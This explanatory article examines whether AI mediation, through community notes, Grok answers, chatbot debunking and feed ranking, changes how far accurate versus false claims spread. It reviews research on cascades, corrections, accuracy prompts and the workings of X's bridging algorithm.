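# Can AI mediation make accuracy matter more in which claims spread online?

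## What would it mean for accuracy to matter more in what spreads?

In AI mediation, an AI system acts between a claim and its audience by annotating the claim, answering questions about it, debating it with a reader, summarising a discussion of it or ranking it in a feed. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write and hold a conversation. Whether AI mediation helps accurate claims spread more and inaccurate ones less is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as spreading.

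Suppose two posts about the same hospital appear on X, formerly Twitter, on the same morning. One is a false report that the hospital has run out of insulin and is turning diabetics away. The other is a true report that a flood in the operating theatres has stopped all surgery for a week. The two are about equally alarming and easy to repeat.

An AI system can now intervene with these posts in five ways. It can annotate them by drafting a community note, a short sourced annotation that X shows under a post if raters of differing views find it helpful. X displays only notes that mark a post as potentially misleading (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*), so a note confirming the flood could never appear. An AI system can also answer when a reader replies to either post and asks Grok, X's own assistant, whether the post is true. An assistant here means an LLM product that people question directly.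 It can persuade, since someone who believes the insulin story may discuss it privately with a chatbot and come away with a different view or a firmer one. If residents are quarrelling about the hospital, it can mediate by drafting a statement that most of them would sign. And it can rank posts, since the feed's algorithm helps determine how many people see each one.

The truth-spread link is how much further accurate claims spread than inaccurate ones of similar appeal. It can be expressed as the expected reach of a true post divided by the expected reach of a false one. At 1, accuracy makes no difference to spread; above 1, accuracy increases it, and below 1, accuracy reduces it. The claims need to have similar appeal because otherwise the ratio would mostly measure how sensational they were.

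### Belief, sharing and reach

Researchers seldom directly measure the relationship between a claim's accuracy and how far it spreads. They more often measure belief discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones, or sharing discernment, which is how much more willing they are to share true claims than false ones. Neither measures reach, which depends on who follows the sharer and what the platform does with the post.

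An intervention can change what people share without changing what they believe. One example is the accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether a post is true. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), the network researcher Johan Ugander cited work by psychologists in which such prompts reduced the sharing of false news without affecting the sharing of real news. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy prompt's effect on belief by having 749 US adults rate the believability of true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.12 points wider with the prompt than with no prompt, but the confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.46, so there was no detectable gain. The two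 findings involve different people and different claims, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the pattern makes sense because a reminder can stop someone from sharing a story they already half doubted without teaching them anything about it.

Reach can also change while beliefs and tastes stay the same. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose, and neither the supply of news nor public interest in it accounted for the fall. Measures can differ even for a single post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that when X attaches a community note, views fall by much less than reposts do. A chatbot that talks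 one reader out of believing the insulin story has improved that reader's beliefs, but it may not have affected the story's reach if the reader was never going to share it.

### Why general distrust is not discernment

Lowering belief in everything is an easy way to lower belief in false claims. Wack and Warren call believing a false claim "incorrect acceptance" and disbelieving a true one "incorrect rejection". The table below shows invented numbers for 100 readers of each hospital post.

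| Outcome | At the start | After a general fall in trust | After a gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True post, believed | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| True post, doubted (incorrect rejection) | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| False post, believed (incorrect acceptance) | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| False post, doubted | 65 | 75 | 75 |

In both cases, the number of readers who believe the false post drops from 35 to 25, so a researcher who tested only false claims would judge both changes equally successful. Belief discernment, the gap between the two "believed" rows, stays at 25 points after the general fall in trust but rises to 40 in the last column.

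The distinction matters more because people do not seem to be mostly gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 experimental articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (a standardised difference, Cohen's d, of 1.12). They were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true (d = 0.32), so they erred towards scepticism. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to cut belief in false news. People on X also seem to doubt both true and false posts. Wack and Warren looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026 and on which Grok gave a plain verdict. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. That figure is rough because Grok is itself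 an AI system, but it would have to be badly wrong for incorrect rejection to be a minor problem.

Some remedies do produce the outcome in the middle column. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation lowered the credibility of accurate information as well as false claims. LLMs can also become too sceptical of true claims. Guo and colleagues briefed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the persuasion strategies common in misinformation and had it rate claims as if it were various US adults. On claims for which the model reported no factual basis for its rating, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44, because its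 ratings of true claims fell and its ratings of false ones did not. When they added a reminder that persuasive language does not by itself make a claim false, the gap widened to 1.96. None of the briefings lowered human participants' belief in true claims. The full briefing did not significantly improve their discernment overall, though it improved it by 0.42 points on claims they found unfamiliar.

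### Do false claims travel further?

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral provide the best-known evidence on spread in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, found Twitter replies that linked to those fact-checks, and traced each reply to the post it answered and to that post's retweets. This produced about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Its size is the number of users in it, its depth is the number of hops from the original post to the farthest repost, and its breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth.

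Retweet cascades of false news were larger, deeper, broader and faster than those of true news in every category, and the gap was widest in politics. True news rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True news also took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people. Follower counts don't explain the difference, since people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers. With the original poster's followers, activity and account age held constant, users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false news roughly equally.

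Fact-checkers may choose unrepresentative claims to check, so Vosoughi and colleagues also had three students judge 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had touched. The results were nearly identical. This only partly resolves the concern, because an algorithm built to detect rumours had picked out those cascades. The comparison was still between true and false rumours, and most true news is not a rumour. An earlier, smaller study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which Vosoughi and colleagues discuss in a note, found more shares per rumour for true ones and little difference in depth.

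The false rumours were measurably more novel than the true ones, so the 70% figure does not compare claims of similar appeal, and the effect of falsity alone could be smaller. Each independent post of a claim was also counted as a separate cascade, and true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. A claim whose individual posts spread less can therefore still reach a large audience if enough people post it.

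Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are large, so they compared true and false cascades of equal size. The structural differences almost entirely vanished. When they applied the same method to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the structural differences remained. True and false news still differed in cascade size, which follows from what they call infectiousness, the rate at which content passes from person to person.

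Juul, in the slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, gives the intuition with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person may infect others until they recover. A cascade of four people always takes exactly three infections and four recoveries. A higher infection rate makes big cascades more common, but it doesn't affect which infected person passes the infection on next. Cascades of four people therefore look alike on average, whatever the infection rate.

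Ugander told Stanford News that demoting accounts with huge followings or flagging long chains of reposts would slow true and false news equally. Such measures could target false news if it spread in a distinctive shape, but otherwise they would reduce reach without changing the link between truth and spread. Changing that link requires making false claims in particular less infectious, or true ones more so.

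Newer evidence suggests that the handicap persists in a milder form. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analyzed nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites on seven platforms, mostly from January 2024. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern held on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole cause. On X, the only platform with data on views, the relationship between quality and views was a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people post much more of it.

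The 7% and 70% figures measure different things. Mosleh and colleagues rated publishers, and a poor publisher can print a true story. Their result also comes more from weak engagement with a few famous outlets, such as the *New York Times*, than from strong engagement with the worst sites. Still, the two studies agree on direction, so the fair starting assumption is that accuracy is currently a slight to moderate disadvantage for a single post.

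### A branching example

A small difference in infectiousness can become a large difference in reach. Let each share lead, on average, to R further shares. One post then yields R shares in the first round, R² in the second, R³ in the third, and so on. If R is below 1 the series has a finite sum:

expected cascade size = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R at 0.9 for both hospital posts, each has an expected size of 10, and the truth-spread link is 1. Now suppose an AI system lowers R to 0.8 for the insulin post alone. Cutting the resharing rate by one-ninth halves that post's expected size to 5 and raises the link to 2. If the system instead made readers warier of everything, and R fell to 0.8 for both posts, both would shrink to 5 and the link would still be 1.

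R is roughly the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that each viewer shares it again. Ranking mainly affects how many people see a share, while notes, answers and persuasion mainly affect whether they share it again.

How much leverage there is depends on where R starts. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, reconstructed retweet trees from two data sets and estimated R at 0.90 for web links shared in October 2010 and at 0.46 for tweets about the 2015 Irish referendum on same-sex marriage. At 0.46, the same cut of one-ninth takes the expected size from 1.85 to 1.69, a drop of only 9%. So an intervention may do a great deal against content that is close to going viral and hardly anything against the rest. (The 0.90 is probably on the high side, since the sampling favoured links with large cascades.)

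In real feeds, the author of the first post may have far more followers than the people who repeat it. If the first post draws s direct reposts, the expected size becomes 1 + s/(1 − R). For a celebrity whose post draws 1,000 direct reposts, that is 10,001 at an R of 0.9 and 5,001 at 0.8. Actual sizes also vary enormously around the average. In the data of Gleeson and colleagues, most reposts led to no others and a few led to a great many, so how far any one false post spreads is largely a matter of chance.

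Researchers also disagree about whether R stays the same as a cascade grows. Gleeson and colleagues found it roughly constant from one generation to the next, but *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) reports that social influence weakens with depth. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody outside the platforms sees the true tree of reposts. X and several of its rivals credit every repost to the original author, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains, so researchers have to infer who got the post from whom, with errors that grow with the cascade.

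Posts also compete for attention. Gleeson and colleagues got a better fit from a model in which people who follow many accounts are less likely to retweet any given message. If attention is that scarce, slowing the insulin story may leave a little more room for the flood. Ranking also creates a feedback loop. Engagement can bring a post more views, which bring more engagement, so R depends on how well the post has already done.

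Timing may matter most for AI mediation, because a note or an answer usually arrives after the post has started to spread. If the cut from 0.9 to 0.8 takes effect only after the fifth round of resharing, the expected size of the false cascade is about 7, compared with 5 if the cut is immediate.

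## Do corrections change what people believe and what they share?

Debunking a false claim means giving people evidence and reasons against it. The results of debunking by human fact-checkers are the benchmark for the AI results in later sections. Their corrections reliably make beliefs more accurate, usually by a modest amount. The effect on sharing is harder to determine, because people often share a claim without considering whether it is true.

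### How far a correction moves belief

A typical experiment compares three conditions. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, for example, participants answered questions about a claim either straight away, after reading misinformation, or after reading misinformation and then a factual correction. The difference between the last two groups' answers is the effect of the correction. Comparing the corrected group with the first group shows whether the misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected.

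Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants and found that fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random who had seen a fact-check and one who hadn't, the first would hold the more accurate belief roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fact-checks did nothing. The effect was weaker when fact-checkers graded claims on a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim or checked campaign statements. Participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also reduced it substantially.

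*Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found effects about four times as large (d of 1.14 to 1.33). The gap probably comes from what people believed beforehand. In the studies behind *Debunking*, presenting the misinformation had a very large effect (d of 2.41 to 3.08), which suggests that most participants had no firm view until the experimenters gave them one. A belief picked up ten minutes ago is easier to remove than one about a politician someone has disliked for years, so 0.29 is the better benchmark for political claims online.

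Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested a total of 22 fact-checks simultaneously across Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They worked with fact-checking organisations in each country, according to IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas reading the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. On these averages, people who read both the false claim and the fact-check were better informed than people who had read neither. Many of them must have half believed the claims before the experiment, and the fact-checks reduced that belief too.

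Most of the effects Porter and Wood found were still apparent more than two weeks later. The effects of other interventions have faded faster. Hoes and colleagues showed participants two Facebook posts in a mock newsfeed. When they surveyed their US sample again after a week, they found that all the effects had gone. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* raises the concern that experiments may also overstate how well corrections work, because they deliver them straight after the misinformation. On a real platform, a correction can come hours or days later.

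Interventions are hard to compare across studies because each team uses its own headlines and questions. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy, avoids this problem by testing nine prominent interventions in an identical setting. Its 33,233 participants in the United States judged true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the interventions improved both belief discernment and sharing discernment, so debunking is one workable method among several.

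The content of a correction also matters. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis in which fact-checking specific conspiracy claims, including dates, timelines and numbers, worked better than encouraging people to be sceptical in general. Offering another explanation for the events also helped. An LLM can provide fact-checks and explanations for whichever version of a theory a person believes, which is a large part of the argument for using chatbots to debunk conspiracy theories.

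### What a correction leaves behind

People often still rely on misinformation to some extent after a clear and credible correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). For example, a reader who accepts that a rumor about a hospital running out of insulin was false may still feel that the hospital is badly run and drive to another one.

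Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction vary widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies and found a small remaining influence (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). *Debunking* found a far larger one (d of 0.75 to 1.06), which was larger still when people had thought up their own reasons to believe the misinformation. Porter and Wood's averages suggest none. Misinformation that barely persuaded anyone has little influence to continue, so these results are less contradictory than they look. The insulin story is more likely to keep influencing someone who has already explained to a friend why it makes sense.

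Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. The account that posted the insulin story would therefore be the best to correct it.

Thomas Wood and his colleagues found no evidence in any of the four countries that corrections backfire by strengthening belief in the false claim. Wood told IET that when they began this work, about five years earlier, the consensus was that corrections made people more entrenched. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* likewise reports that false claims continued to influence Chinese university students after correction, but that the corrections did not backfire. Walter, Cohen and colleagues found that corrections have less effect on people whose prior beliefs oppose them, but even a much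 weaker effect need not become a backfire. For a platform deciding whether to correct a false post, the realistic risk is that the correction achieves little.

### Labels on the post itself

A platform can put a short warning on a post so that readers see the claim and the correction together. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, though how much depends on the label's design and the labeled content.

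The people who most need warning labels may be the least likely to trust them. MIT Sloan notes that conservatives in the United States tend to see and share more misinformation than other people, and that they trust fact-checkers less. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, analysed 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Each participant judged true and false posts, either with no labels or with labels on a high proportion of the false ones. The labels worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. However, real platforms label a much smaller share of false posts, and this matters for the posts they miss.

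### Why people share what they would not believe

In the best-known experiment on the gap between belief and sharing, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false political headlines, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Whether a headline was true had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate, but only a small effect on whether they would share it. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* found the same pattern with headlines about the pandemic. People were willing to share stories they could apparently have identified as false if asked. Yet an overwhelming majority of people say it is important to share only accurate news.

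According to the inattention account, people care about accuracy but forget to consider it because social media feeds draw their attention to other things. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains how to test this. Reminding people about accuracy should help if they have forgotten to consider it, but should change nothing if they share false stories knowingly, to troll or to cause chaos. Researchers usually remind participants indirectly, by having them rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline before the sharing task. In the COVID-19 research, this nearly tripled sharing discernment.

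Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 such experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, including 11 previously unpublished ones. The 26,863 participants rated how likely they were to share each headline, and the table converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average willingness to share | No prompt | After a prompt |
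|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |

Accuracy prompts cut willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and had no significant effect on willingness to share true ones. Sharing discernment, the difference between the two, rose by 72%, but that figure is large mainly because discernment was so low to begin with. Even after a prompt, people were about three-quarters as willing to share a false headline as a true one. Either the prompts were too weak or inattention only partly explains why people share false headlines.

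Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2023) favour an explanation based on habit. Likes and reshares reward people for posting, and after enough repetition they post automatically. In their experiments, Facebook users with strong sharing habits made little distinction between true and false headlines, while people with weak habits were choosier. Participants who were rewarded for sharing accurate information kept sharing more accurately after the rewards stopped. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue that meaningfully reducing misinformation therefore requires a different reward system, because attention-grabbing posts currently collect likes whether or not they are accurate.

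According to the partisan-motive account, people share what helps their side. The 2021 experiment provides some support for this, since a headline's political slant affected sharing more than its truth did. Partisanship affects belief differently. Pfänder and Altay looked at 14 papers in which participants judged headlines that did or didn't suit their politics. People were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases, but they were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other side (by d = 0.78). They showed no significant credulity towards news that favoured their own, as they should have if partisans believed anything convenient. The motive account is also hard to reconcile with the finding that Pennycook and Rand's prompts worked about as well across the political spectrum.

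All three explanations may be right, each for different people. A check at the moment of sharing would mostly help someone who had forgotten to think about accuracy. A habitual sharer may click past it, and a partisan who already knows the story is doubtful would learn nothing from it.

### Prompts in real feeds

Survey participants know they are in an experiment, and saying they would share something has no consequences for them. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested prompts on actual behaviour in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. On Facebook, they randomly assigned 33 million users to see either ordinary ads or the same with a few replaced by accuracy prompts, an average of 3.2 prompts per user over three weeks. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative group of users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it.

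Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the study, the first prompt reduced the chance of doing so again within the hour by 2.6%, or about six people in 10,000. The number of other posts they shared did not detectably change. Over the full three weeks, however, the prompts had no detectable effect on misinformation sharing. The Twitter experiments used far more reminders, about three a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 different videos. Among active users who had previously shared misinformation, the chance of sharing links to low-quality sites fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. Frequent reminders seem to sustain the effect, although the studies also differed in platform, population and definition of misinformation.

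In the branching example, if every potential sharer of the insulin story had just seen a Facebook prompt and reacted like those earlier sharers, R would fall from 0.9 to about 0.88 and the expected cascade from 10 people to about 8. The 10% fall in the survey experiments would reduce the cascade to about 5. For a post that starts with an R of 0.46, the Facebook effect would shrink the cascade by only 2%. These figures overstate the likely effect, because few people will have seen a prompt in the hour before they come across a particular post.

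A second field test on Twitter went wrong because few of the targeted users saw the videos. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) used ads to target 967,640 users with either a video that teaches people to recognise emotional manipulation or a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. But they estimate that Twitter's ad system showed a video to only about 7.5% of the targeted users, and they could not tell which ones. If the manipulation video had cut bad sharing by 5% among those who saw it, the fall across everyone targeted with it would have been under 0.4%, so the null result is very weak evidence about whether the video works.

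Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that changing the number of hours they counted before and after the ads could produce different, and even opposite, significant effects. The Facebook result depends on a 60-minute window, so some of this caution applies to it too, despite the much larger sample.

Platforms could use a stricter rule than the ordinary accuracy prompt, which lets people share a post they have just called false. *Self-certification* describes a simulated feed in which participants could share a post only if they had first marked it as true. Both methods rely on what the user already knows, so somebody who sincerely believes the insulin story will pass either check and share it.

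An AI system could look up a claim when the user goes to share it and add the missing information. The nearest evidence is not very encouraging. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) discusses a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which warnings from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than warnings from news media, the public or AI did. But that experiment predates today's assistants and tested how people react to a warning's source. An LLM that explains what is wrong with the post and links to the hospital's statement might do better, or people might find it annoying and switch it off. There seems to be no field test of such a check yet.

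### What happens to the claims nobody corrects

In 2020, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. They called this the implied-truth effect. A reader who sees that the platform labels false stories may assume that an unlabelled story has passed a check.

Even a small implied-truth effect on each post can do damage, because so many posts are unlabelled. Suppose a platform labels 10 of every 100 false posts. If each label lowers belief in its post by 9 points, a rise of only 1 point in belief in each of the other 90 cancels the gain. Unlabelled true posts may also become more believable, which would offset some of the harm to discernment. In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared. Readers who saw both kinds of label had less reason to take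 a missing label as approval.

Hoes and colleagues found that corrections can also lower belief in true claims. In the United States, fact-checks that stressed who had made the false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and belief in true claims by 0.11. Fact-checks that stressed the claim itself lowered belief in false claims by 0.37 points and did not significantly lower belief in true ones. In Poland, however, only the fact-checks that stressed the claim significantly lowered belief in true claims. None of the effects in Hong Kong were significant.

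In the United States, both styles of fact-check improved belief discernment, but none of the media-literacy tips or news reports about misinformation did. In Poland, none of these interventions improved it, and one kind of news report made it worse.

Better discernment doesn't guarantee more accurate beliefs overall, because people come across many more true claims than false ones. The US fact-checks, for example, lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 and in true claims by 0.11. Applied to everything a person read, those changes would make that person's beliefs more accurate on average only if false claims made up more than about 23% of the total. Most people see far less misinformation than that. Pfänder and Altay similarly argue that when most news is true, doubting true stories may do more harm to people's beliefs than accepting false ones.

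Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are worse at recognising true news than false news has an important exception. In most of the studies they analysed, the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, which may favour stories that are easy to see through. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets in real time and had people rate them soon after publication. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were less discerning than the meta-analysis average and erred towards believing too much. AI systems on a live platform will have to check new claims like these, so their users may not always be too sceptical.

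Still, if people reject many true claims, a system that only labels claims false leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Confirming true claims could increase both belief in them and their reach. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated fact-checks of true and false posts on 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa. Wack and Warren cite it as evidence that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* (Aruguete, Batista and colleagues, 2024) compared confirmations of accurate information with refutations of false information in four countries, and found that people were more willing to engage with the confirmations. Confirming that the operating theatres have flooded, with a date for the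 next operations, gives people something accurate to pass on, while refuting the insulin story mostly gives them a reason not to share something.

Fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations. Wack and Warren report that only 11% of articles from the US fact-checker PolitiFact and 29% of those from Snopes rate a claim as true or mostly true. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and about 74% of its checks in their data confirm the claim. Researchers have also neglected confirmations. Walter, Cohen and colleagues planned to include favourable fact-checks in their meta-analysis but dropped them because there were too few studies.

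## How does a crowd-sourced note come to be shown?

On X, volunteers write and rate corrective notes, and a formula determines which ones readers see based on agreement between people who usually disagree. The formula doesn't check notes against the facts, so the accuracy of displayed notes depends on how closely this kind of agreement matches the truth.

### From proposal to display

To join the programme, a user needs a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of X's rules, according to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. New contributors can only rate notes. They can write notes once they have a record of reliable rating.

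Suppose a contributor proposes a note on the false post about the hospital, saying that its pharmacy has insulin in stock and linking to the hospital's statement. At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If the note scores high enough, it gets helpful status and X displays it under the post. If raters agree that it is unhelpful, X collapses it, so that even contributors must click to read it. Otherwise it keeps its original status, "needs more ratings".

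Most notes are never shown. By October 2026, contributors had written roughly 2.5 million notes that flagged a post as misleading, and about 11% of them had helpful status in the public data that Wack and Warren analysed. Even a prolific contributor can have a low success rate. Fortune (2025) reports that the most prolific English-language contributor, a bot-like account that flags crypto scams, submitted more than 43,000 notes between 2021 and March 2025, and only 3.1% of them were shown.

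A displayed note can later disappear, because the algorithm keeps updating a note's status as new ratings come in (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). X normally locks the status after two weeks.

### The bridging algorithm

X's bridging algorithm tries to predict how each rater will rate each note. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a team that includes three members of X's Community Notes staff, give the core formula:

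predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is how favourably raters rate notes in general.
- i_u is how generous rater u is compared with other raters.
- f_u is rater u's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint that note n appeals to. Their product raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash.
- i_n is the note's remaining appeal, after generosity and viewpoint have explained as much as they can. This is the note's helpfulness score.

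The method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each rater and each note. The algorithm infers f_u from who tends to agree with whom, without being given anyone's politics. In practice, f_u lines up closely with the left–right divide, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

In the core model, a note needs a score of about 0.40 to be shown. For example, suppose the insulin post has become a political story and attracts two proposed notes. The plain note says that the hospital has insulin and links to its statement. The blaming note adds that the governor's opponents invented the shortage. The same 100 people, 80 supporters of the governor and 20 opponents, rate both notes. Let f_u be 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, let μ be 0.3, and assume everyone is equally generous,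 so i_u is 0.

| | Blaming note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who rate it helpful | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Opponents who rate it helpful | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

The formula has to reproduce each camp's average rating. For the blaming note, this means 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 for supporters and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0 for opponents, so f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.2. For the plain note, both camps average 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5.

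A simple average can't distinguish the two notes because supporters outnumber opponents four to one. In this example, the formula gives each camp the same weight, however many of its members rate the notes. If the camps had been the same size, the blaming note would have averaged only 0.5, and a simple average would have distinguished the notes too.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls i_n toward zero. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, while the evidence pushing the score away from zero grows with each rating. If m is the score that the ratings alone would give, n is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the penalty, then with everything else held fixed:

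i_n = m × n/(n + λ)

With an invented λ of 5, the plain note would score 0.25 after 5 ratings, 0.40 after 20 and 0.48 after 100, even if the proportion of favourable ratings never changed. A good note therefore stays hidden until enough people have rated it, but this delay protects readers from notes that a few early raters happened to like.

X has since added other checks to this core process. According to a March 2025 change to X's documentation, every note waits at least 30 minutes before display so that it can gather more ratings. A separate model predicts whether a note will later lose helpful status, based partly on sudden bursts of ratings and on how raters have treated other notes on the same post. If the model predicts that it will, X can hold the note back for up to 180 minutes. X has calibrated the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes whose final status is helpful, which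 is a high limit given that a false post may be spreading during the delay.

Other changes adjust the threshold for showing a note or aim to show notes sooner. X (2025) holds a note to a higher threshold when more raters mark it "incorrect" than their usual behavior would predict. X's Community Notes account has also announced a test of a new scoring method, the "Gaussian Model", that could show many more notes. It has also announced early previews of notes whose first ratings are strongly positive and come from people with different perspectives.

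### Does agreement track accuracy?

Suppose the governor's opponents rate the plain note unhelpful only because it helps the governor. Its score falls to that of the blaming note or lower, and X doesn't display it, even though every word is true. The formula can't distinguish an accurate note that one camp dislikes from a biased one.

The research institute IDZ (2025) argued in a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that bridging filters out accurate but polarising notes and so helps misleading claims on polarising subjects go unchallenged. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found signs of this in a year of X's data. Roughly half of displayed notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. The estimate of half rests on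 an LLM classifier and a manual review of only 50 notes. Of the widely shared false claims it sampled about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% received a visible note.

They also suggest that X may be unable to fix this without losing some of the trust that people across the political spectrum have in community notes. That trust might fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by lowering the threshold and measuring trust.

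Wack and Warren's data allow a rough test of whether raters agree more often on accurate notes. In their sample of posts that users had asked Grok to check, 7.0% of those that Grok judged false had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. Contributors wrote notes flagging 25.4% of the false posts and 10.0% of the true ones. Raters then agreed on a note enough for X to display it on 27.5% of the flagged false posts and 15.5% of the flagged true ones. So agreement does favour accurate notes, by a factor of about 1.8, but contributors' choice of which posts to flag made a bigger difference, a factor of about 2.5.

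These figures also suggest how often displayed notes are wrong. Grok rated about 80% of the posts with a displayed note as false. Of the displayed notes on posts it rated true, 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. That leaves roughly one displayed note in eight that seems to contradict an accurate post. The real figure could well be lower, because Grok will have wrongly rated some of these posts true. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search-based model check a sample, it contradicted about 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts that it could resolve. Nudo and colleagues also cite several studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks were about as accurate as experts'.

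Coverage is weaker, since nearly three-quarters of the false posts that had attracted a critical note displayed none. Some of those notes no doubt should not have been shown, but a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Nudo and colleagues, found that most misleading posts with an accurate note available never showed it.

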